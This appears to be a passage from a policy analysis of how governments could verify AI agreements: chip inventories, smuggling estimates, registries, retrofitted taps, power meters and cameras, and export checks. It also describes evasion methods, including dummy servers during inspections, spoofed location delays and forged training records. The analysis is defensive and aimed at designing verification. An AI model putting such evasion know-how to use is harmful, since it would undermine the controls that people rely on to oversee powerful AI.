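| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | Late 2028 to late 2031, if work starts in December 2026 |
| CNAS, with deployment time from Ansari | On-chip mechanisms | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034, if work starts in December 2026 |
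| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Fully tamper-proof chips | 6 to 12 years | About 2032 to 2037, counted from early 2026 |

The last row is based on a table in the CNAS report, which gives a development time of four to eight years for fully tamper-proof hardware. The forecast subtracts about a year for progress since the report and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres. It would add another year if chip companies wait for governments to write the rules first.

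Scher and Thiergart's range already includes the time for new chips to spread. Its slow end comes just before 2032, the earlier of Ansari's two closing dates, while the CNAS estimate falls after that date. Whether work that starts now can finish before an early closing therefore depends on which estimate is used. Two years looks impossible for anything that needs new circuits, because Feynman's deadline has passed. Five years would require the circuits to be in chips by late 2029 and to spread within about two years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists lead time among the questions that need more research, and none of these estimates comes from a chip company's published production plan.

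Governments can have weaker verification much sooner. CNAS recommends starting with firmware on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident, so inspectors can see whether anyone has interfered with them, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. Governments may never need tamper-proof chips if rivals allow regular inspections, but otherwise they may have to wait until the late 2030s.

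### How quickly would new chips take over?

The four years for deployment depend on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Suppose the stock's computing power multiplies by $g$ each year, every new chip has the feature, and nobody retires old ones. After $t$ years, the share of computing power without the feature is

$$g^{-t}$$

AI chip sales have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grows at that rate, chips without built-in verification fall to 10% of the total in two and a half years and under 3% in four. At 1.5-fold growth, they would make up 20% after four years. An agreement that limited chip production would therefore slow the spread of the verification hardware it relies on, unless owners scrapped old chips or moved them to monitored sites.

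The real share of old chips would fall more slowly at first, because Nvidia sells several generations at once and Huawei might not take part. The formula also leaves out the number of old chips, which would stay the same and which matters more according to Scher and colleagues.

Verification hardware could be deployed before there is a treaty. CNAS notes that features in the most powerful chips need not be used immediately, and with FlexHEG, governments could install the hardware first and agree on the rules later.

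### What has to start early

Scher and Thiergart separate the mechanisms that governments could introduce quickly in a crisis from those that need years of preparation. The second group includes FlexHEG, chip and supply-chain tracking, and the protection of model weights from theft.

Another proposal is to build chips that can run models but can't practically train them. Countries could go on using AI while inspectors concentrated on the chips capable of training. Developing and testing such a chip would take at least two years, and mass production would take longer. Such a chip may not be possible. Some current inference chips lack operations that training needs, but a skilled state could run those operations on other chips or approximate them.

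Schemes like Shavit's, in which a verifier repeats parts of a training run, need a data centre that both sides trust. Each side has to be confident that nobody at Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or another supplier has planted a weakness in the equipment, which is harder than constructing the building. Scher and Thiergart think this could take years of joint work. Open-source processors are easier to check but far slower than the best AI chips. The two governments could begin this joint work without waiting for a new generation of chips.

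## Can the world's AI chips still be counted?

New circuits and trusted data centres do nothing about chips that inspectors don't know exist, so an agreement has to start with the baseline inventory of existing chips. Suppose a country declares two million chips and lets inspectors into every building that holds them. Unless the inspectors have their own figure for how many chips the country has acquired, they can't tell whether two million is all of them or half. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors who can't find hidden sites will monitor only the computing power that its owners choose to show.

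Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on counting chips rather than looking for data centres, partly because secret sites may be hard to find and can be used together. Their method needs a reliable first count, after which cameras or on-chip features make sure no chip is removed unnoticed.

### Building the inventory

The count would start at the factories, where inspectors would ask the fabs how many processor dies they made, the packaging firms how many chips they assembled, and the memory makers how many stacks they shipped. *If Anyone Builds It*, a website accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggests monitoring chip testing and server assembly too. Inspectors could then check the figures against each other. For example, an H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers shipped 5.5 million stacks for H100s and the packaging firm reports a million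 finished chips, half a million stacks are missing, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some will have been faulty, so the inspectors would ask for the scrap records.

Inspectors next check sales and shipping records. Nvidia often sells to server makers and distributors, who sell to the company that will run the chips, so inspectors have to follow serial numbers through each sale and compare the invoices with customs papers.

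Owners then declare the serial number and building of each chip they hold. The agreement has to specify who counts as the owner. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, for instance, and without a clear rule, two parties might both declare the same chips, or neither might declare them.

On site, inspectors pick serial numbers from the declaration and look for those chips, which exposes an owner who has sold some and still lists them. They also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the declaration, which exposes undeclared ones. They need to check only a small sample. If an owner of a million chips has secretly moved 1% of them, the chance that $n$ random checks find no missing chips is about $0.99^n$, so 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, sampling in declared buildings can't find chips in undeclared buildings.

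For that, inspectors need the overall balance. The number of missing chips is

$$M = P - (D + S + X)$$

where $P$ is the number produced, $D$ the number declared and confirmed, $S$ the number unsold or in transit, and $X$ the number destroyed with proof. A retired chip in a storeroom belongs in $D$, because somebody could plug it in again. A balance of zero is only as good as $P$. A country that concealed part of its own production could present perfect books.

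The term $S$ is substantial. Epoch AI roughly estimates that four million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. They were with server makers, in warehouses or waiting for electricity. Inspectors would have to stop shipments on the day of the count or track every delivery under way.

### What outsiders can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how many chips can be traced without inspectors. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Public sources identified the facilities for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips.

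Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is lower because newer chips are faster than the H100. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had about 520,000 at the end of 2025, equivalent in computing power to 852,000 H100s. Inspectors checking serial numbers would have to count the 520,000 physical chips.

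The share in located facilities has since risen to an estimated 46%, according to Epoch AI on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database now covers 99 sites, up from 86 in September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave the share as 44%. If running capacity has multiplied by 2.6 since the end of 2025, it is now around 42 million H100-equivalents, with about 22 million of them at unlocated sites, compared with 17 million in the estimate that gave the 15% share. The number of chips in unknown places may therefore have risen even though their share fell, but the range is too wide to be sure. Most of these chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites and misses many of those under 100 megawatts, and an owner could give the address.

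Customs records give a rougher estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own production. China's share is about twice what it is in Epoch AI's ownership data, perhaps partly because those data leave out smuggled chips and cover a different period.

"Traced to an owner" is also a weaker claim than it seems, because Epoch AI has no list of serial numbers. Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, checks the result against the companies' capital spending, and converts dollars into chips. The inputs can differ widely. Meta planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, while the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. For Google's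 own chips, Epoch AI gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so nobody could tell from public data if Google left a million of them out of a declaration.

The totals are also uncertain. For most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high estimate is about twice the low one, though the Nvidia figures are more precise. An inventory accurate to within a few per cent would therefore require access to the companies' books.

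Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The reasoning is plausible for the 3.36 million held by other owners, including dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, and Tesla, which has about 120,000 H100-equivalents. But the million is a guess, and it depends on the companies already identified declaring everything they own.

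### What a 5% error amounts to

A 5% discrepancy, which would be acceptable in many stocktakes, amounts to 1.01 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. That is enough for ten clusters of 100,000, or about two-thirds of the largest known AI data centre.

The same percentage also hides more every year. With a stock $S_0$ growing by a factor $g$ each year, an error rate $e$ leaves

$$U(t) = e\,S_0\,g^{t}$$

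chips unexplained after $t$ years. Total AI computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. The last two rows below assume that this continues.

| Date | World stock (H100-equivalents) | 5% of it | Clusters of 100,000 | Error that would hide one such cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 12 million | 0.6 million | 6 | 0.8% |
| End of 2025 | 20.2 million | 1.0 million | 10 | 0.5% |
| End of 2026 | 53 million | 2.6 million | 26 | 0.2% |
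| End of 2027 | 137 million | 6.8 million | 68 | 0.07% |

The lower an agreement's limit, the more accurate the chip count must be. Breaking the loosest of the proposed bans within 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, or 1.4% of the stock at the end of 2025. Inspectors with full access to the chipmakers' records might detect a gap that large. Breaking the strictest takes only 290, or one chip in 70,000. Ordinary breakage and clerical mistakes would leave far more chips than that unaccounted for, so an agreement with such a low limit can't rely on chip accounting alone.

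A discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean there is a secret cluster. A million missing chips might be a thousand from each of a thousand careless owners, which would be much less dangerous than a million held by one government. But the balance alone doesn't show which is the case.

### How chips drop out of the records

Smuggling is the best-studied way that chips go uncounted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

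Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips had been smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up indictments and press investigations, which allege nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle and got 700,000. The two results are reasonably close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Epoch AI thinks they may have detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips.

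Other estimates are lower, with ranges that overlap.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates aren't independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Some of the underlying evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

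Epoch AI assumes that smugglers did not get their chips from Nvidia's largest customers. Most of the 660,000 smuggled chips should therefore be among the 3.36 million with other owners, making up about a fifth of them. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up nearly half, and they alone would exceed the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

The chip count failed to balance at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The comparison didn't show where the other roughly 50,000 chips were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. An inspection at the time of sale isn't enough either. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory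 visit by Nvidia staff.

Customs records can fail to balance in the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is unusually large.

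Legal resale also makes chips hard to trace. When a cloud company replaces its older servers, a dealer may split them up and sell the chips in small lots, and nobody has to tell Nvidia. Records disappear when a small owner goes bankrupt or a dealer closes. An owner could also report chips as scrapped and sell them, so inspectors would need to witness the destruction or see the remains. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because it expects their effect to be small while the stock is growing fast.

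Epoch AI's total covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leaves out smaller ones such as Biren and Moore Threads. It also omits earlier chips, because its data starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Coverage of China is especially weak, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats public data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

### Could the count wait?

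There is a good case that the world's AI chips could still be counted. Chipmakers and big cloud companies keep detailed records for their accountants, tax authorities and warranty departments, and those records will still exist if governments wait until 2030 to ask for them. Seven companies own the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could trace: the five biggest American owners, CoreWeave and xAI. Their declarations would cover 78% of the stock.

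Most chips are also new, because the stock grows so fast. If factories began registering every chip in January 2027 and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the register would cover 85% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2028, even if nobody found any older chips. Old chips wear out as well. *If Anyone Builds It* puts their typical life at a few years, although Epoch AI says experts disagree and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still running.

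A late count could still work for an agreement that covers only the largest runs of the day. Under a ban on a fixed level of ability, the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the world's total. If a government had collected all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, it would still have 390,000 after five years. A run of $10^{27}$ operations in 100 days needs only 290,000.

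Waiting also increases the number of missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Another year like 2025 would give inspectors another 480,000 to find, enough for almost five clusters of 100,000. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether smuggling will keep growing. The authorities have disrupted several large operations, but the end of Nvidia's H200 sales in November 2026 may have given Chinese buyers a new reason to smuggle.

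So a late inventory could probably still count the great majority of chips accurately. An earlier start would leave fewer chips uncounted, and factories could begin recording serial numbers and first buyers long before anyone signs a treaty.

### Chip registries

A registry keeps an inventory of chips current by recording every later sale, move and retirement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. The eighth, Al Ramiah and colleagues' Compute Pause Button, tracks chip production instead.

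To register existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting and supply-chain records with intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand at short notice. Whistleblowers can reveal sites that appear in no records. An amnesty might also encourage owners to declare their chips. Selling chips under American export controls isn't illegal inside China, so some owners there may have little to fear at home from declaring them, but they would hesitate if a declaration exposed their foreign suppliers to prosecution.

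Less ambitious schemes would begin with sellers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme or something similar, under which sellers check and record who their buyers are. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already gathers some of the same information from certain foreign cloud companies. The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported chips, is not yet law.

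*If Anyone Builds It* suggests banning the manufacture of new AI chips if governments can neither monitor production nor stop smuggling. A ban would stop the stock from growing, but it would also prevent everything useful the new chips could have done. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to confirm that production had stopped, and find the chips already sold.

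## Can verification be added to chips already in use?

Inspectors who find a chip still don't know what it is computing. Almost all AI chips now in use are legacy chips, made without features for verifying an agreement. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock at the end of 2025 had about five times the computing power of four million H100s. A cheaper option is a retrofit, which adds verification to the chips or to the building that holds them.

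| Method | What it can show | What the owner must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Which chip it is, roughly where it is, and what system software it runs | Installing the update and leaving it on |
| Network tap | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Devices on the cables, and a way to decrypt samples |
| Power and timing measurements | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Meters on servers or racks |
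| Cameras and seals | Whether anybody moved or opened the hardware | Visits by inspectors |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether the declared inputs give the declared results | Storing data and code, and submitting samples to a trusted machine |
| Monitored site | Whether the chips are all present, and off when they should be | Losing the choice of where to keep them |

### Which methods work without trusting the chip?

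Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and grouped the options into six layers. Each layer is a set of methods that could catch violations without the other five, if somebody built all of it:

1. security features in the AI chip, which record and sign what it does
2. network taps
3. analog sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running sampled work
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
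6. national intelligence work

Only the on-chip layer requires inspectors to trust the AI chip itself, and chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single technique protects chip production well enough. Inspectors using a tap or a meter can instead pick a supplier they trust, keep the device simple and replace it if somebody finds a flaw.

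The methods that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to the first Gemini models. Any of them might report a violation, as might the builders and electricians at a secret site. But a government could watch its staff for signs of disloyalty. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that every relevant employee regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, each for the same length of time, so that the government can't tell who talked. A small, loyal team could still keep a secret, and a project needs fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

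Baker and colleagues expect these programmes to need little preparation. They don't say how many years the three technical layers will take, but think a cheat could probably get round all of them until researchers have made substantial progress. In November 2024, before the funded projects lapsed, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test a version of FlexHEG, the separate guarantee processor, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

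### Firmware updates

New firmware is the fastest retrofit because it doesn't require changing the hardware. On chips that already have secure boot, the manufacturer could sign an update that keeps records for inspectors and stops anyone from switching secure boot off. However, Baker and colleagues point out that companies have tried to lock devices this way before and left holes that attackers could use. The first code a chip runs is often in read-only memory, so no update can repair a flaw there.

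Location checks have a similar weakness. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that engineers could add hardware to existing chips to confirm their location, but warns that a well-resourced attacker could steal the key it relies on. A firmware update might therefore expose a smuggler who resells servers, but it is weak evidence about a government with its own hardware laboratory, because that government could practise the attack on one chip in private for as long as it liked.

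### Taps on the network

Taps are most informative between individual chips, where they can record the numbers that make up a computation. Nvidia's links between chips are proprietary and carry terabytes a second, and the memory is in the same package as the processor, so companies would have to redesign some hardware to add taps. Links between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to tap, but a tap there misses whatever happens inside a server. Either kind of tap would fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds, so it could keep only random samples.

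*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the taps at the outer edge of the data centre instead. All traffic in or out passes through a gateway device, which rewrites the parts of each data packet where a cheat could hide a message, such as unused header fields and the exact timing. The device then hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility.

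If an owner misreports a fraction $p$ of the records, $k$ random checks catch at least one false record with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which contain no electronics, give the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the owner can confirm that no secrets are leaking out with the hashes.

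This design makes the results of a forbidden training run hard to get out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody else is guarding the building. The design would be a serious obstacle for a company that wanted to sell a forbidden model, but less of one for a government that wanted to use the model on site. If the model did AI research, for example, its most valuable output might fit on a page that an employee could memorise.

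They intend the gateway for sites with 100,000 chips or more, and expect a small team to build a demonstration version in a few months. So far it is a specification without test results. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also presents a design, partly to find out where other researchers disagree. Amodo's one-rack pilot is the closest to a field test in 2026. A single rack can show that the parts work together, but not that they would survive years of attack in a building with thousands of racks.

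Inspectors could also limit the traffic instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but the groups couldn't exchange training updates quickly enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

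Low-communication training makes the limit harder to set. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to every token it sends, so 2 gigabytes equals the traffic from about ten million tokens. A group of chips that legally served that many tokens between rounds would have enough bandwidth to cheat. A bare token fits in about four bytes, so inspectors could make the limit about fifty times tighter if operators removed the packaging before the text left the group.

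### Power and timing

A power meter can show that a chip is busy, but not how many useful operations it is doing. Depending on the work, a chip may run at under 1% of its top speed or at around 90%. Its power use also depends on memory traffic, temperature and the type of arithmetic.

One way round this is to count the hours that chips were switched on and see whether the declared work explains them. If the owner declares $D$ operations on chips that can do $R$ operations an hour at top speed, and $u$ is the share of top speed that a well-run job achieves, the work should have taken

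$$H=\frac{D}{R\,u}$$

chip-hours. Suppose an honest company runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, at 40% of top speed. Inspectors assume 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training. The declared work then explains only 19.2 million hours. In the other 4.8 million, the chips could have done about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, seven times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If inspectors assumed 40% to avoid accusing honest companies, an owner who really achieved 50% could hide a run in the difference.

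Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to shrink this margin. Inspectors could help inefficient companies speed up their work, perhaps with compensation, or compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. The most precise measurements might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. The researchers think off-chip methods suit the early years of an agreement best, because a small unexplained share of computation becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

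### Cameras, seals and repeated work

Cameras require the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that if governments let them in, inspectors could immediately begin counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. The IAEA already uses tamper-evident cameras at nuclear sites, where its inspectors read the recordings. Seals on server cases would show whether somebody had opened them. These measures stop an owner from unplugging a tap or removing a server unnoticed, but they don't reveal what a chip is computing.

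Inspectors can check a declaration by re-running samples of the work on a machine that both sides trust, as in Shavit's scheme. They also have to rule out forgeries. A cheat might join the records of two different training runs, leaving one false step that random samples would probably miss. Or the "training" program might copy finished weights out of a data file. Possible defences include requiring the owner to train on the data in a random order and checking that each saved copy of the model has memorised the data it was just trained on. These defences have had only limited testing.

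An honest owner's results must also match when the work is rerun. This looks achievable for inference. Baker and colleagues found six causes of variation, such as rounding errors and random word choices, and a fairly simple way to remove each. Training is harder to repeat exactly. If inspectors saw harmless mismatches every day, they might start ignoring them and could then miss real cheating.

### Which agreements can existing hardware verify?

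*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that governments can verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, but that verifying others would take major investment. The paper makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that training can be split across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency.

Governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, since the members would run it together. They could also verify agreements to share knowledge or chips, provided the sender accepted the risk of misuse. But they could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which a limit on training would require. Harack and colleagues expect verification of such rules to be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". Detailed rules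 for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then.

One of their schemes for data centres combines simple verification devices installed at each site with a jointly checked data centre that can test confidential records without revealing them. Neither part requires a new generation of AI chips, so governments could build the system even after chipmaking had spread to more countries.

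### Moving chips into monitored sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather legacy chips while engineers were still perfecting these devices. Owners would have to bring any group of chips above the 16-H100 limit into a monitored facility. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one gathers chips this way. Large data centres could presumably become monitored facilities themselves, so smaller owners would have to do most of the moving.

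The chips could keep running existing models. Inspectors would first determine whether a group of chips was doing inference or training, then whether the treaty allowed the work. If they couldn't verify what a chip was doing, the operator would have to switch it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

Switching chips off removes most of the technical difficulty. An inspector may struggle to tell a training run from a weather simulation by its power use, but can easily see that a meter reads zero. However, the owner loses the use of expensive hardware because nobody can prove it is being used within the rules. A government with many legacy chips might refuse to sign, or might sign and hide some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether off-chip methods can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. If they can't, the treaty's effect on the economy would depend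 on how many chips had to stay off.

Monitoring large sites would also help against cheats who had small hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that such a cheat would still want to use the monitored clusters, because most of the computing power would be there. It therefore proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on those clusters for forbidden methods.

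### Would new chips make the old ones irrelevant?

If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips without a verification feature will soon make up a small share of the total, but their number will stay the same until they start to fail. The table assumes that every new chip has the feature and nobody retires old ones. It starts from the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026.

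| Years after the feature becomes standard | Share of capacity with the feature | Legacy capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53 million |
| 1 | 60% | 53 million |
| 2 | 84% | 53 million |
| 3 | 94% | 53 million |

After three years the uncovered share looks small, but the legacy chips could still fill about 180 clusters of 290,000 H100-equivalents, with each cluster able to do $10^{27}$ operations in 100 days. Most of these chips would be in the data centres of companies that had declared them, so the danger comes from the undeclared remainder.

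Starting later would hardly change the percentage of capacity covered. If the feature became standard three years from now, it would still cover 94% of capacity three years after that. But the legacy stock would have grown $2.5^3$-fold before the feature became standard, to about 830 million H100-equivalents. If owners hid the same fraction of it, inspectors would have almost sixteen times as much hidden capacity to find.

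Chips eventually fail, though experts disagree about how soon. Companies often retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A government hiding a cluster has less reason to care about efficiency, and it can keep spare chips in a warehouse. A hidden stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents would take almost eight years to fall below 290,000 if 10% failed each year, and a little over two years if 30% did.

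Under a ban on a fixed level of ability, even rapid failure wouldn't be enough. If a fraction $f$ of the hidden chips fails each year while the compute needed for a forbidden model falls by a factor $r$, the hidden stock becomes less useful to a cheat only if

$$r(1-f)<1$$

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, more than 67% of the chips would have to fail each year to keep pace, or more than 90% if it falls tenfold. It wouldn't help much if every chip failed at exactly five years, because even at the threefold rate the compute needed would have fallen 81-fold by the end of the fourth year. Waiting for old chips to fail is therefore reasonable only for agreements about the largest runs of the day, or for a fixed limit on operations if the chips wear out quickly.

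### How much do retrofits reduce the urgency?

For chips that owners declare, retrofits remove much of the reason to rush new circuits into production, because governments can introduce cameras and power cuts after signing an agreement. Better taps and meters would mainly let more of those chips keep working. Waiting for this equipment would be expensive for the owners, but an agreement would still be possible.

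Retrofits can't help with chips that inspectors can't find. A feature built into the chip could, because it travels with the chip. For example, a chip that stopped working without a new licence every few months would be of little use to whoever had hidden it. But the feature would have to be there before the chip disappeared, and it would have to resist tampering by a government's engineers. That level of security takes the longest to develop. A weaker version rushed into production might stop ordinary smugglers, but it would do little about the most dangerous hidden chips.

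The more urgent jobs are to record where new chips go, test taps against people trying to defeat them, and build a data centre that rival governments both trust. If the testing and building take the five years that Harack and colleagues allow, an effort started now would finish at the end of 2031.

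## Does verification depend on supply-chain leverage or on consent?

A country that controls the chip supply chain can impose checks on its customers as a condition of sale, provided they have no better supplier. Rival governments have to agree to inspect each other or to build a data centre they both trust, whoever made the chips. If chipmaking spread, the supplier would lose its leverage, but an agreement between rivals would still be possible, though more complicated.

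### What buyers and rivals will accept

Suppose American chips are worth $V$ to a buyer and the best alternative is worth $A$. The checks impose a burden $C$, which includes lost privacy as well as money. The buyer puts up with them only if

$$C \leq V - A$$

Huawei's chips are scarce and weaker than American ones, so Washington can ask a lot of most foreign buyers today. The Carnegie Endowment recommended in 2025 that Washington use chips as leverage, while treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably. But alternatives are a limit on that leverage, and once one is worth as much to buyers as American chips, even a trivial check drives them away.

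A rival deciding whether to sign a treaty makes a different calculation. Let $R$ be what the other side's restraint is worth to it, $q$ the probability that the other side really complies given the checks, $L$ the cost of limiting its own AI, and $I$ the burden of admitting inspectors. It signs if

$$qR > L + I$$

None of this depends directly on who made the chips. More factories raise $I$, and the chance of a secret one lowers $q$, so a treaty gets harder to reach and may need more members, but the reason for wanting one remains. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah, even though neither country supplied the other's missiles.

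Export conditions also apply only to foreign customers. Washington can demand a location check from a Malaysian cloud company, but that check doesn't limit Google or reassure China about Google. Ansari's closing dates of 2032 and 2036 describe how long chip manufacturing stays concentrated, so they mainly indicate how long supply-chain leverage will last. For a treaty between rivals, cheaper training and hidden chips matter more than that concentration.

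### Checking exported chips

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods that the United States could introduce in about a year. They wrote for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, but they think the agency would still be short of resources. They would therefore give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

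The effectiveness ratings below are theirs and apply to export controls. The last column adds what would have to change in a treaty with China.

| Method | Checks | Effectiveness | Change needed for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Low | Add Chinese chipmakers' records |
| On-site inspections | Location | High | Use inspectors from both sides |
| Fixed cameras | Location | Medium | Let both sides examine the cameras |
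| Directed video walkthroughs | Location | Medium | Let either side direct them |
| Random returns of chips | Location | High | Send chips to a joint laboratory |
| Response delays | Location | High | Share control of servers and keys |
| Customer checks | User | Medium | Little use if the owner is a government |
| Audits of customer checks | User | Medium | Little use if the owner is a government |
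| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Use | Low | Little use against a state project |
| Audits of cloud capacity | Use | Medium | Include Chinese cloud companies |

Response delays are the cheapest way to keep watching a chip after it has been installed. Like the stronger versions of Nvidia's location check, they use the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server. With several servers, the chip's position $x$ has to satisfy

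$$|x - s_i| \leq \frac{c\,t_i}{2}$$

for every server $i$, where $s_i$ is the server's position, $t_i$ the round-trip time and $c$ the speed of light. Each server draws a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 5 milliseconds to rule out China. This is why Avellar and Grunewald want dense networks of servers near countries where smuggling is likely.

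A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because a congested network or a roundabout route also adds delay. If the verifier allows generously for slow networks, a smuggler can use a fast private fibre line to make a distant chip look close. Anyone who takes over one of the servers can falsify the reply times. The method also can't locate chips in trucks and warehouses, because a chip must be switched on and connected to reply.

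Under random returns, which don't rely on the network, BIS would pick a serial number from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip that had gone to China would be hard to get back in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s), and BIS could lend the owner a substitute. Embassy staff would need training to spot serial numbers moved from one chip to another, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

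Inspectors on site can be fooled too. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly filled the gaps with dummy servers carrying the right labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An inspector should check that machines run and, preferably, obtain signed proof of identity from the chips. AI can also now generate a false live feed for a video inspection. Auditors can make this harder by giving the staff unpredictable instructions and placing each fixed camera in view of another.

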